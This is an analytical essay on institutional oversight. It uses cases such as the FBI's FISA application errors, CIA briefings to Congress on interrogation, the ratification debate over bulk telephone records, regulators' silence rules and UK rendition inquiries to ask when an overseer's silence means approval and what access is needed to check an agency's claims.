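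The agency was in fact collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Wyden knew this because he sat on the intelligence committee. He had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance, but the programme was secret, so he could not contradict the answer in public. His staff later asked Clapper's office to correct the answer, and the office declined.

The public learned of the programme in June, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about it to journalists. For the three months between the hearing and the leak, viewers without a security clearance had good reason to think that a well-informed senator had received a straight answer. Clapper first called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could give in public, and later wrote to the committee that it had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had misunderstood the question. Prosecutors never charged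 him.

### The Carter Page applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government, so it depends on the FBI to get the facts right. In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which are meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The agent in charge of a case must put a document supporting each factual statement in the application into a "Woods File", and a supervisor must review the file and sign a form confirming that it is complete.

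In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports 17 significant errors or omissions. One concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer who had supplied some of the allegations. The applications overstated how much of his earlier reporting the FBI had corroborated. Procedures required the case agent to show this description to Steele's FBI handler, but the agent did not, and the handler later told investigators he would have rejected it.

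The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four applications the court had approved for surveillance of an American citizen had not established probable cause, the legal threshold for surveillance.

### Why scandals give no error rate

Investigators had reason to expect trouble in both cases. They opened the CIA's files after the agency had destroyed evidence, and they opened Page's after a long political fight over the investigation of Trump's campaign. The two cases therefore don't show that agencies mislead their overseers most of the time.

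Suppose one agency gives a seriously false account in 2 briefings out of 100, and another in 40 out of 100. If investigators examine only briefings that a leak has already cast doubt on, they will find falsehoods in nearly all of them at both agencies. The results will look the same, even though the second agency gives false accounts 20 times as often. Judging an agency by its scandals can also make it look better than it is, because nobody counts the false accounts that never leak.

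An overseer can study a scandal to learn how false statements get past the people who should catch them. But to learn how often this happens, the overseer has to pick cases without knowing whether anything is wrong with them.

### The sample of 29 applications

After the Page report, the inspector general wanted to know whether the errors it described were an anomaly. His auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 of the 3,399 applications to monitor Americans that the FBI had made in five years. They tried to match each factual statement in an application with a document in its Woods File.

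For four of the 29 applications, the FBI could not find the original Woods File, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 apparent errors or unsupported statements each. They published these preliminary results in March 2020. The court then ordered the government to explain how serious the problems were, and FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications, looking for evidence in the Woods Files and elsewhere in the FBI's records.

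The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final figures. The department reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications to the court, and judged four of them material to the court's decision. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked adequate support for a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere.

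| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application said that the person supported a particular group, but the evidence showed support for a cause |
| Different from the source document | 93 | It said that the person had returned from a country of concern, but the document named one on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | It dated a review of records to November instead of July |
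| Typographical | 38 | It quoted "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document found | 17 | It said that a source had heard something from the person's relative, but the file did not mention a relative |
| Wrong origin | 15 | It attributed information from an informant to social media |

### How bad were the errors?

The department told the court that none of the 209 errors, including the four material ones, affected whether there was probable cause. Lawfare similarly described most of the mistakes as technical. The FBI also pointed out that, of the about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked, it found 64 (about 2.4%) to be wrong or unsupported. Only one of the 64 was material.

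The department could say that nearly every statement was correct even though the auditors could say that nearly every application contained an error, because each application contained about 190 statements. If each statement independently had a 2.4% chance of being wrong, only about 1 application in 100 would be free of errors.

For a judge, the most useful figure is probably the share of applications with a material error. The four material errors fell in three applications, so about one application in ten contained a mistake that could have mattered to the decision, which is less reassuring than 4 errors out of 209.

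It also depends on the department's judgement of what was material, because the auditors did not assess materiality. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General gives some reasons for caution. FBI field staff dismissed 30 of the auditors' concerns that department lawyers later accepted as errors. One field office described an omission as "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", but the lawyers later classified it as material. The FBI told the press in July 2020 that the non-material errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. It did not mention that 124 of the 201 it had found by then were of other kinds. On the other hand, the department had an awkward court order to answer and reported many trivial mistakes it could have disputed, so it does not seem to have been hiding much.

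Sloppy paperwork seems to have been normal at the FBI, but the sample does not show that failures as serious as those in Carter Page's case were. In *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020), emptywheel argued that his case was typical because the inspector general had found only 8 unsupported claims in the first Page application and 16 in the last, compared with an average of 20 problems per application in the sample. But that average fell to about seven errors once the FBI had searched its other records. The department also found that the errors in Page's case had undermined the legal basis for at least two of the applications, which it did not find for any of the 29 in the sample.

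### The 2021 follow-up

In March 2020 the FBI also began to check whether it had a Woods File for each of more than 7,000 applications since January 2015. In November 2020 the department told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" all the files. The inspector general's 2021 audit found that at least 183 files had been missing or incomplete. The FBI official in charge explained that the original file counted as accounted for if a field office could put together a new one before the deadline. The department's statement, which was meant to reassure the court about the FBI's record-keeping, was therefore true but misleading, because the court could not have worked out from it how many files had been missing.

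The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, to get a mix of offices and types of case, so they did not project the results onto the other 3,370. The pandemic then stopped them from adding more. Still, they did not choose applications because something looked wrong with them, and all 25 that they checked for problems of this kind had some. If only 85% of all applications had had such problems, a random sample of 25 would have produced that result less than 2% of the time. The sample is too small to give a precise rate for material errors. Even if it had been random, finding them in three of 29 applications would have been compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

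The auditors mostly checked whether the file supported what the application said, and did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out. In Page's case, some of the worst failures were omissions. For example, Steele's main source had contradicted him on several critical points in interviews with the FBI, but the FBI kept relying on Steele in its applications to renew the surveillance without mentioning this. A Woods File could have supported every sentence of such an application without revealing the omission. In May 2020 the department's lawyers began reviewing a sample of applications for missing facts as well, which takes much longer because they have to read the information the FBI had but did not use.

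## Does an overseer's silence count as approval?

Agencies and companies often defend a disputed activity by pointing out that they told their overseer about it and the overseer did not object. They may mean that the silence made the activity lawful, that the overseer's members approved of it, or that the activity was probably sound because somebody competent looked at it and found nothing wrong.

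An overseer's silence can give legal permission without indicating approval. Suppose a safety regulator has 30 days to object to a factory's design, and the company may build if it hears nothing. The regulator's only chemical engineer is on leave, and the deadline passes without an objection. The company may now lawfully build, but nobody at the regulator approved of the design, and the silence is no evidence that the factory is safe.

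### The legal case for acquiescence

Acquiescence is an overseer's failure to object, treated as a sign of acceptance. American courts have given it weight mainly in disputes over the president's powers, which the Constitution describes in a few vague phrases.

The best-known statement of the idea that silence can count as approval comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a case that the president lost. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He reported this to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, 6–3.

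Justice Felix Frankfurter voted with the majority, but he wrote that a "systematic, unbroken" practice by presidents could become a "gloss" on their constitutional powers if Congress had long known about it and never questioned it. Lawyers now call this historical gloss. Frankfurter reviewed the earlier seizures and found only three comparable ones, all in the second half of 1941, which he thought were far too few to establish such a practice.

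Justice Robert Jackson, who also voted against Truman, described a "zone of twilight" in which Congress has neither granted a power nor denied it. He thought congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" might sometimes enable a president to act alone in that zone, at least as a practical matter. He did not think this argument helped Truman, because Congress had already set other procedures for seizing property.

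Congress's acquiescence helped the president in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that was suing Iran for more than $3 million, argued that the president had no power to suspend its case. The Supreme Court agreed that no statute specifically authorized the suspension. But presidents had been settling such claims since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed a law to help distribute the proceeds. The court concluded that Congress had implicitly approved the practice.

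A sensible reason for the doctrine is that governments and companies plan around settled practices, so overturning one that Congress had left in place for a century would be disruptive. But even in *Dames & Moore* the court relied on more than silence, since Congress had passed legislation that took the practice into account. A year-old secret programme known to a handful of legislators would fall far short of Frankfurter's conditions.

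### Why legislatures fail to act

In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012), the law professors Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison criticised the way courts infer acquiescence from Congress's inaction. They point out that this inference depends on Congress defending its powers against the president, as James Madison expected it to. But members are often more loyal to their party than to Congress, and voters give them little credit for defending its powers. Bradley and Morrison think courts should still consider historical practice but be slower to treat inaction as acceptance.

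The president's veto makes inaction even harder to interpret. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so a programme the president supports can survive even if every member of the House and 66 of the 100 senators vote to end it.

In February 2008, for example, both chambers of Congress passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation techniques in the Army Field Manual, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. President Bush vetoed it in March and the House failed to override the veto, so the law stayed as it would have been if Congress had never considered the matter.

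Many bills never reach a vote, because party leaders control the timetable. Legislators may also not know that a programme exists, or they may dislike it but disagree about what should replace it, or believe that it is already illegal and expect a court to stop it.

### Notice without approval

US intelligence law requires the executive to tell Congress about its intelligence activities, but under section 501(a)(2) of the National Security Act, the reporting rules do not make the intelligence committees' approval a condition for starting one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Howard Baker successfully pressed for a provision in the 1980 oversight law that makes this explicit.

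An agency that has given proper notice may go ahead without waiting for an answer. But it cannot claim that the members who heard the notice authorised anything, because it did not ask them to.

Members who object do have some influence. They can complain to the president, who may reconsider. The leaders who know about a covert action could also urge their committees not to replenish the contingency reserve, which the CIA normally uses to pay for the start of such operations and which Congress has to refill each year. Peter Hoekstra, by 2009 the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, rejected colleagues' claims that they had been powerless. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told a reporter, adding that he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed. But he and Bush belonged to the same party, so his complaint may have carried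 more weight than a Democrat's would have.

The conditions of a restricted briefing make objecting harder. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President Bush in January 2006 that members at such briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. The executive often briefs only the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* explains that this practice has no basis in statute and that the briefings are generally oral. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said that under the Bush administration he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert. But according to the report, arguably no statute restricts whether the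 four may share what they hear with the rest of their committees. The secrecy seems to have rested largely on custom and the executive's insistence.

Since 2010, a president who limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight has had to give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must also either give all members of the two intelligence committees access or explain why not. This gives more members a chance to object eventually, but the executive still does not need their approval.

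### Did Congress ratify the collection of telephone records?

A legislature ratifies a programme when it later does something, such as re-enacting or funding it, that counts in law as approval. Ratification is usually a stronger argument than acquiescence because the legislature has acted rather than stayed silent. When Congress re-enacts a statute without changing it, American courts presume that it knew how courts and agencies had interpreted the statute and that it adopted their interpretation. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records raised the question of whether Congress can adopt a secret interpretation in this way.

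Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, allowed the FBI to obtain court orders for records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used it to order telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and nobody could know in advance which ones. The court kept its opinions secret. Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011 without changing its wording.

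After the 2013 leak, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court published an opinion in which Judge Claire Eagan held that Congress had ratified this interpretation in 2011. She conceded that the presumption might be easy to overcome when legal decisions are classified. But in February 2011 the Justice Department had sent both intelligence committees a report on the programme, describing the orders as covering "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies". In its cover letters, the department proposed making the report available to every member of Congress and offered staff to answer questions. The Senate then voted 72–23 to extend section 215, and the House voted 250–153.

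Eagan thought courts did not need to ask how many of the 535 members had read the report. In her view, they should look at what Congress did as a whole and presume it had prepared properly. Members could have debated the programme in secret session, as both chambers had done on other intelligence matters in the previous decade. About six weeks later, a second judge adopted her analysis in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-158 Memorandum and Primary Order* (2013), writing that each member had had "the opportunity to learn about" the collection.

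The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It held that section 215 did not authorise the programme, because a record is not "relevant" to an investigation merely because it might be useful in a future one. The court added that re-enacting a law cannot change its plain meaning.

They also looked at what members had been able to find out. In 2010, members could read a classified paper on the programme, but only in secure rooms and for a limited time. They could not bring their staff or discuss the programme with them afterwards. In 2011, the Senate committee shared the paper with other members of its chamber, but the House committee did not, which left most representatives "in the dark".

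This contradicts one of the facts the surveillance court relied on. Eagan had inferred from the Justice Department's letters that every member would have access to the 2011 report, but the letters described only what was supposed to happen. Representatives first elected in November 2010 who did not join the intelligence committee seem to have had no chance to read either paper before they voted. The surveillance court heard only from the government, which the Second Circuit suggested might partly explain why the two courts disagreed.

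The Second Circuit accepted that courts should not normally count how many legislators knew about an interpretation. Members cannot read every court decision, so few laws would ever be ratified if courts did this. But it pointed out that interpretations are normally public. Citizens and interest groups can read them and lobby against the ones they dislike, so a legislator who has heard nothing about an interpretation can reasonably guess that it isn't controversial. Congressional oversight that relies on such complaints is known as "fire alarm" oversight. People cannot complain about an interpretation that is kept secret from them, so the absence of complaints is not evidence of what they would think of it. The controversy that followed the leak suggests that many would have complained.

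The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had already rejected the ratification argument in January 2014. The board objected that applying the doctrine here would make it harder for the public to know what the law is and to hold representatives accountable for their votes (quoted in Techdirt, *Civil Liberties Board Completely Destroys Arguments*, 2014).

The surveillance court has a reasonable point about responsibility. A senator who ignored an invitation to read the paper and then voted to renew the law cannot put all the blame on the executive. This is a reason to criticise the senator, but not evidence that he or she approved of the programme.

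Judge Robert Sack pointed out, in a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a statute. Section 215 briefly lapsed on June 1, 2015, according to the ACLU, and Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a 180-day transition. Opponents asked the Second Circuit to stop the collection at once, but it refused. The judges, who had earlier declined to infer approval from two renewals, held that Congress had now authorised the programme by statute until November 29, Lawfare reported.

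### The CIA's briefings in 2002 and 2003

The dispute over telephone records was about what Congress as a whole had accepted. The CIA briefed congressional leaders on its interrogation programme, but the participants could not agree on what the members had heard. In 2009 the agency gave Congress a chart of 40 briefings and hearings, titled *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)*. The first four entries cover the period when objections might have changed the programme most.

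| Date | Members | Topics, according to the CIA |
|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2002 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi (House) | The techniques, including their use on Abu Zubaydah |
| September 27, 2002 | Bob Graham and Richard Shelby (Senate) | The same |
| February 4, 2003 | Pat Roberts (Senate); John Rockefeller separately, at a later date | The techniques "in considerable detail", including waterboarding, and the existence of videotapes |
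| February 5, 2003 | Goss and Jane Harman (House) | The techniques, the tapes and the plan to destroy them |

Two or three committee staff attended each briefing. All four briefings took place after the CIA had begun using the techniques on Abu Zubaydah in August 2002, so no objection from these members could have prevented that first use.

Goss, who chaired the House committee in 2002 and later ran the CIA, gave an account that supports the agency's. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *CIA Lying to ABC about Torture Again* (2009), he wrote that the CIA had briefed senior members that autumn on the techniques and their development. He also recalled that the members had supported the programme.

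Pelosi, then the committee's senior Democrat, remembered it differently. She wrote in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009) that the September briefing was her only one, and that it covered techniques the administration was considering for future use and government lawyers had found legal. Her spokesman said the briefers had said they had not yet used waterboarding, according to Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009). But the CIA had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah the month before the briefing. Pelosi later acknowledged that an aide had told her in early 2003 that the CIA was using the technique.

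Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, recalled even less. In an interview quoted in emptywheel's *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009), he said the general topic was detainee interrogation and that nobody mentioned waterboarding or enhanced techniques.

The meaning of the members' silence depends on whose account is right. If Goss is right, Pelosi heard that the CIA was using the techniques and did not try to stop it. If Pelosi is right, she heard about a plan that lawyers had cleared and could have expected to hear more before the CIA carried it out. If Graham is right, he did not know there was anything specific to object to.

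The written records do not settle the matter. The CIA's memorandum on the September 27 briefing is a single paragraph stating that it took place, and the Senate committee has no record of its own. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, two days after the House briefing a CIA lawyer deleted a sentence from the draft memorandum about it, which had recorded that those attending "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". Jose Rodriguez, who headed the agency's Counterterrorism Center, replied "short and sweet" to the edited version.

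The deleted sentence suggests that the briefers described the techniques in enough detail to raise doubts, though it does not show whether they admitted to having used them. Because the sentence was deleted, anyone who later relied on the final memorandum would have thought the members had been quieter than they were.

According to the memorandum on the February 2003 Senate briefing, Roberts "gave his assent" to destroying the interrogation videotapes, but he later disputed this. Nobody can check who is right, because the agency that wanted his consent produced the only record of it.

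The chart contained mistakes. When Graham first asked the CIA when it had briefed him, the agency gave him four dates. He checked his detailed notebooks and found no briefing on three of those dates, and the agency conceded that he was right. The chart lists only the fourth. It also places Goss among the members at a briefing in March 2005, when he had already left Congress to become the CIA's director. emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors* counted errors in the agency's account of at least seven briefings. NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list* reported three more apparent errors, one of which the CIA acknowledged. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had cautioned in his cover letter that the information came from old files and notes made at the time. He left it to Congress to decide what had happened.

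### Objections that did not show

Some members did respond. Graham, the committee's chairman, asked in late 2002 for his staff to visit interrogation sites and interview the interrogators. The CIA refused. It discussed in internal emails how to "get off the hook on the cheap", and decided to delay its next update until Graham had left the committee in January 2003. Graham had not formally objected to anything, but his request to send investigators can hardly be read as approval.

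Harman wrote to Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, within days of her first briefing in February 2003. She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and urged the agency not to destroy the tapes. emptywheel's *WaPo Doubles Down on Conflict over Truth* (2009) cites the letter as evidence that she knew what was going on and had concerns about whether the policy was wise. Muller replied that it would be fair to assume the executive had considered policy as well as law. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005. The public did not see the letter until 2008, so for almost five years Harman looked like another member who had heard about the programme and said nothing.

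In July 2007 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion approving six CIA interrogation techniques. The department argued in part that Congress had endorsed the CIA's programme by passing the Military Commissions Act in 2006. It relied on the CIA's claim that the agency had briefed members of Congress beforehand, including Senator John McCain and the full membership of both intelligence committees, and that none of them "expressed the view that the CIA interrogation program should be stopped" or called the techniques inappropriate.

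The CIA's records contradict this. On September 11, 2006, McCain told his briefers that he considered waterboarding and sleep deprivation torture. That afternoon, one CIA officer asked another in a message whether the senator was "onboard", and the other replied "not totally". On September 27, Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to the agency's director, Michael Hayden, that she was "unable to understand why the CIA needs to maintain this program". Three more senators objected in letters in May 2007, after the vote on the Act but two months before the department issued its opinion.

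Hayden also told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every member of the Senate committee was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program". The full committee first heard about the programme on September 6, 2006, when 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered CIA custody.

### Regulators with rules for silence

Regulators handle too many applications to answer each one at length, so the law often specifies what a company may do if it hears nothing. These rules differ in how much a company may infer from silence.

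Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the federal competition authorities and then wait, normally for 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. If the waiting period expires without a court challenge, the companies may complete the deal, but the Act expressly preserves the government's right to challenge it later. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it proceed, then sued in 2020 to undo it. The commission lost at trial in 2025 because it failed to prove that the company still held a monopoly, not because it had let the deal through in 2012.

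European Union merger law treats silence as approval. If the European Commission misses its deadline for deciding on a merger, the law deems the merger compatible with the common market, even if nobody at the Commission has concluded that it is harmless.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends letters that are easy to mistake for approvals. A company that believes a food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" can send the agency its reasons. If the FDA finds no problem with them, it replies that it has "no questions" at this time about the company's conclusion. The agency states in the letter that it has not itself determined that the ingredient is safe. A company that expects a bad answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, so the companies that receive "no questions" letters are partly self-selected. Still, such a letter is better evidence than a missed deadline,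 because FDA scientists have read the file and could have replied that it was inadequate.

Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, made a more elaborate statement of this kind in October 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is incorporated in Delaware and began as a charity. It wanted to turn the business that the charity controlled into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorney general supervises Delaware charities on behalf of the public and could have sued to block the change. After about a year of review and negotiation, she issued a statement of no objection, subject to conditions:

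- The charity keeps control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The charity's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.
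- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

Jennings's lack of objection is fairly good evidence that she found the new structure acceptable under Delaware law. She had the power to object and had taken time to investigate. After discussions with her and California's attorney general, OpenAI had already abandoned an earlier plan under which the charity would have given up control. But her statement was about who controls the company. It is not evidence that OpenAI's models are safe, since she had not set out to assess them.

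### When silence is informative

An overseer's silence can be weighed like a briefing, by comparing how likely it would be if the programme were sound and if it were unsound. Suppose again that 80 of 100 programmes are sound, and that the overseer objects to 2% of the sound ones, perhaps through a misunderstanding. On average, it stays silent on 78.4 of the 80 sound programmes. How strongly its silence suggests that a programme is sound depends on how many of the 20 unsound ones it would object to.

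| Chance that an unsound programme draws an objection | Unsound programmes that meet with silence | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 | 80% |
| 10% | 18 | 81% |
| 41% | 11.8 | 87% |
| 80% | 4 | 95% |

An overseer's silence is no evidence that a programme is sound if the overseer is no more likely to object to unsound programmes than to sound ones. If it objects to only 10% of unsound programmes, its silence raises confidence by one percentage point. Silence is also weaker evidence when the overseer objects to almost everything, though the effect is smaller. If it objected to 80% of unsound programmes and half of the sound ones, silence would raise confidence from 80% to about 91%.

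An unsound programme draws an objection only if several things happen in turn. The overseer has to learn the relevant facts and understand them well enough to see the problem. It then has to be free to object, and it has to be willing to. The chance of an objection is therefore

chance of being informed × chance of recognising the problem × chance of being free to object × chance of being willing

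where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 80%, which sounds respectable, the product is only 41%. To reach about 80% overall, each has to be around 95%. A single weak step is enough to spoil the result. If the overseer has only a 10% chance of learning the facts, an objection cannot be more than 10% likely, however expert and fearless its members are.

An overseer's silence can count as approval only if the overseer was informed. Most representatives in 2011 could not read the paper on the telephone records programme, so their failure to object is not evidence that they approved of it. The same is true of a member whose briefers left out the important facts.

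An overseer may stay silent because it lacks the expertise or staff to spot a problem. A member who hears a legal argument for the first time, without a lawyer or notes, may not notice what is wrong with it. This was the problem behind Reyes's complaint about going into briefings without experts. A regulator may have the right experts but too few of them to read every file before the deadline.

An overseer may stay silent because they are not free to object. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the intelligence director's public answer about data collection was false but could not say so publicly. Members can sometimes object privately, as Harman did. That makes it more likely that the agency will hear an objection, but not that anyone else will.

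An overseer who disapproves may still be unwilling to object. A legislator may not want to embarrass a president of the same party or, in the year after a terrorist attack, to seem soft on terrorism. Overseers who have already seen a programme go ahead may also hesitate to criticise it, because others will ask why they did not object sooner.

An outsider drawing a conclusion from overseers' silence also has to know whether they really raised no objection. The Justice Department heard about members' reactions from the CIA, which had a reason not to pass on complaints. Suppose overseers object to 80% of unsound programmes but the agency reports only a quarter of their objections. A lawyer who hears of no objection should then be about 83% confident that the programme is sound. A lawyer who had read all the overseers' letters and found no objection would be 95% confident.

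Silence is good evidence of approval only if members of the overseeing body who disapproved would probably have spoken up. Asking them would usually be easier than interpreting their silence. A form with the options "I approve", "I object" and "I have not seen enough to judge" would remove most of the ambiguity, though approval based on a misleading briefing would still be very little evidence that the programme is sound.

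## What access does an overseer need to check a claim?

Suppose a chemical company writes to a safety inspector that it tested the pressure-relief valves on all 200 of its tanks this year and that every valve worked. The inspector could read the letter and ask a few questions, or she could raise the pressure in a tank and see whether the valve opens. The table lists these and the kinds of access in between, from weakest to strongest.

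| Access | What she might discover | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's summary | The letter says 200 tanks, but the site licence lists 212 | Any false statement that fits what she already knows |
| Documents the company chooses | The date on a certificate is wrong | Failed tests that the company left out |
| Primary records that she searches herself | The maintenance log shows eleven failures | Tests that a technician logged but never did |
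| Interviews with staff of her choosing | The technician admits this | Faults that the staff do not know about, or agree to hide |
| Unannounced inspection | Somebody has wired a valve shut | Problems in other places or at other times |
| Tests she runs herself | A valve that everybody believed was sound sticks | Valves she did not test, and faults that appear only in other conditions |

Primary records are the documents, logs and data that people make while doing their work, as opposed to summaries they write for the overseer.

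The order is only approximate. A pressure test shows whether a valve works today, but not whether the company lied about testing it in March. The inspector needs records and witnesses to establish that. If the dispute is about what officials knew years ago, there may be nothing left to test.

### The same events, investigated twice

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, the domestic security service; the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), better known as MI6; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The committee has twice investigated Britain's part in American renditions, which are transfers of prisoners from one country to another outside the legal process. Its access was very different in the two investigations.

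The Intelligence and Security Committee questioned ministers and agency heads for its first inquiry into rendition, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Agencies and Rendition* (2007). It also spoke to campaign groups and relied heavily on official letters. The committee's report, *Rendition* (2007), found "no evidence that the UK Agencies were complicit" in any "extraordinary rendition", meaning a transfer to secret or extra-legal detention with a real risk of torture or cruel treatment.

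One allegation was that a rendition flight had passed through Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Indian Ocean with an American military base. The prime minister had told the committee that no detainees had been there. The committee wrote that it had "confirmed that this remains the case", but its evidence was another letter from the prime minister. Both of the prime minister's answers relied on the same unchecked assurances from the United States. In February 2008 the Americans admitted that two flights carrying detainees had refuelled on the island in 2002.

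The Intelligence and Security Committee was also "satisfied" in 2007 that the agencies had no involvement in the rendition of Martin Mubanga, a British and Zambian citizen whom the Zambian authorities detained in 2002. Records it saw later show that an MI5 officer interviewed him together with the Americans. Zambia wanted to hand him over to Britain, but the prime minister's foreign policy adviser said, in effect, that the government did not want him back "under any circumstances". MI5 knew that the Americans wanted to take him to Guantanamo Bay and raised no concerns with them. The committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) calls the earlier conclusion erroneous and attributes it to the agencies' failure to provide the full facts.

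In 2006 the government reviewed its own files, partly to prepare for the first inquiry. The review missed some very serious cases, although the official in charge had assured ministers that it was "extremely unlikely" to have missed any relevant ones. It made others look innocuous, and for two of these the committee did not learn the detainee's nationality or which countries were involved. The committee later said that fuller information would have significantly altered its conclusions. The two cases were on the list, so a check for missing entries would not have revealed the problem.

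### A court gets a better search

The committee discovered one of these gaps because of a lawsuit. In May 2002 an MI5 officer interviewed Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, while he was detained in Pakistan. In 2008 Mohamed went to court to obtain British documents that might show that his later confessions resulted from torture. MI5 searched its databases for every mention of him and found three times as much material as his original paper file contained. The material included telegrams, sent before the interview, which reported that his captors had deliberately deprived him of sleep.

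MI5 had not given these telegrams to the committee. The best explanation its director general could offer was administrative or clerical error. MI5 also said that it searches more thoroughly for legal proceedings than it had for the committee. An overseer that relies on the overseen body to do the searching cannot judge whether a report of finding nothing reflects a thorough search unless it knows how the search was done.

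SIS then warned, in its answer on another matter, that different search terms might turn up more. The committee called this "completely unacceptable". Its irritation is understandable, but the warning accurately described what a search can prove, and a similar warning would have helped the committee in 2007.

### What the primary records showed

The second inquiry began in 2014. Sir Peter Gibson, a retired judge, had started an independent inquiry into the treatment of detainees, but the government closed it because of new police investigations. The committee took over more than 30,000 classified documents from him and obtained another 10,000 on request. It heard 50 hours of oral evidence, and the work took 30,000 staff hours.

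The documents contained 863 named cases. The committee counted how many raised each of its concerns:

| What the records indicated about British personnel | Cases or incidents |
|---|---|
| Physically mistreated a detainee themselves | 0 |
| Made verbal threats | 9 |
| Were directly involved in mistreatment by others | 2 |
| Saw mistreatment at first hand | 13 |
| Heard about it from a detainee | 25 |
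| Heard about it from a foreign agency | 128 |
| Supplied questions or intelligence when they knew of mistreatment or should have suspected it | 232 |
| Received intelligence from a detainee in similar circumstances | 198 |
| Paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition | 3 |
| Suggested, planned or agreed to a rendition by others | 28 |
| Provided intelligence that enabled a rendition | 22 |
| Failed to act to prevent a rendition | 23 |

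Some cases appear in more than one row, and several rows depend on the committee's opinion of what officers should have suspected. The committee found no "smoking gun" showing that the agencies had ignored mistreatment as a matter of policy. Even so, these figures contradict the 2007 conclusion. The committee described the three payments as "simple outsourcing" of what the agencies knew they were not allowed to do themselves.

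Asking ministers better questions would probably not have produced this information. After the report came out, Jack Straw, foreign secretary from 2001 to 2006, said he had "today learnt much" about the agencies that he had not known, according to The Independent's *UK tolerated 'inexcusable' treatment of detainees by US after 9/11*.

A review's findings also depend heavily on where people look. In 2009 SIS reviewed 137,000 documents, mainly about Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantanamo Bay. Between 2012 and 2014 it reviewed 301,300 documents, covering every country where it had an office, and identified 20 cases of significant concern, half of which reviews in 2006 and 2009 had missed. The committee compared the later results with its own documents and found no further cases.

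The committee still could not be "confident in the evidence base", because officers had left so much unrecorded. In 2007, for example, MI5 and SIS officers watched as an American serviceman slapped a detainee at the end of an interview. No record of the interview from the time exists. The committee knew about the slap only because the MI5 officer described it two years later.

### The witnesses the committee could not have

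By July 2016 the committee wanted to question the officers who had been on the ground. It asked for 23 witnesses from SIS and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5. The agency heads had answered at length, but they had not been involved at the time and knew only what others had told them.

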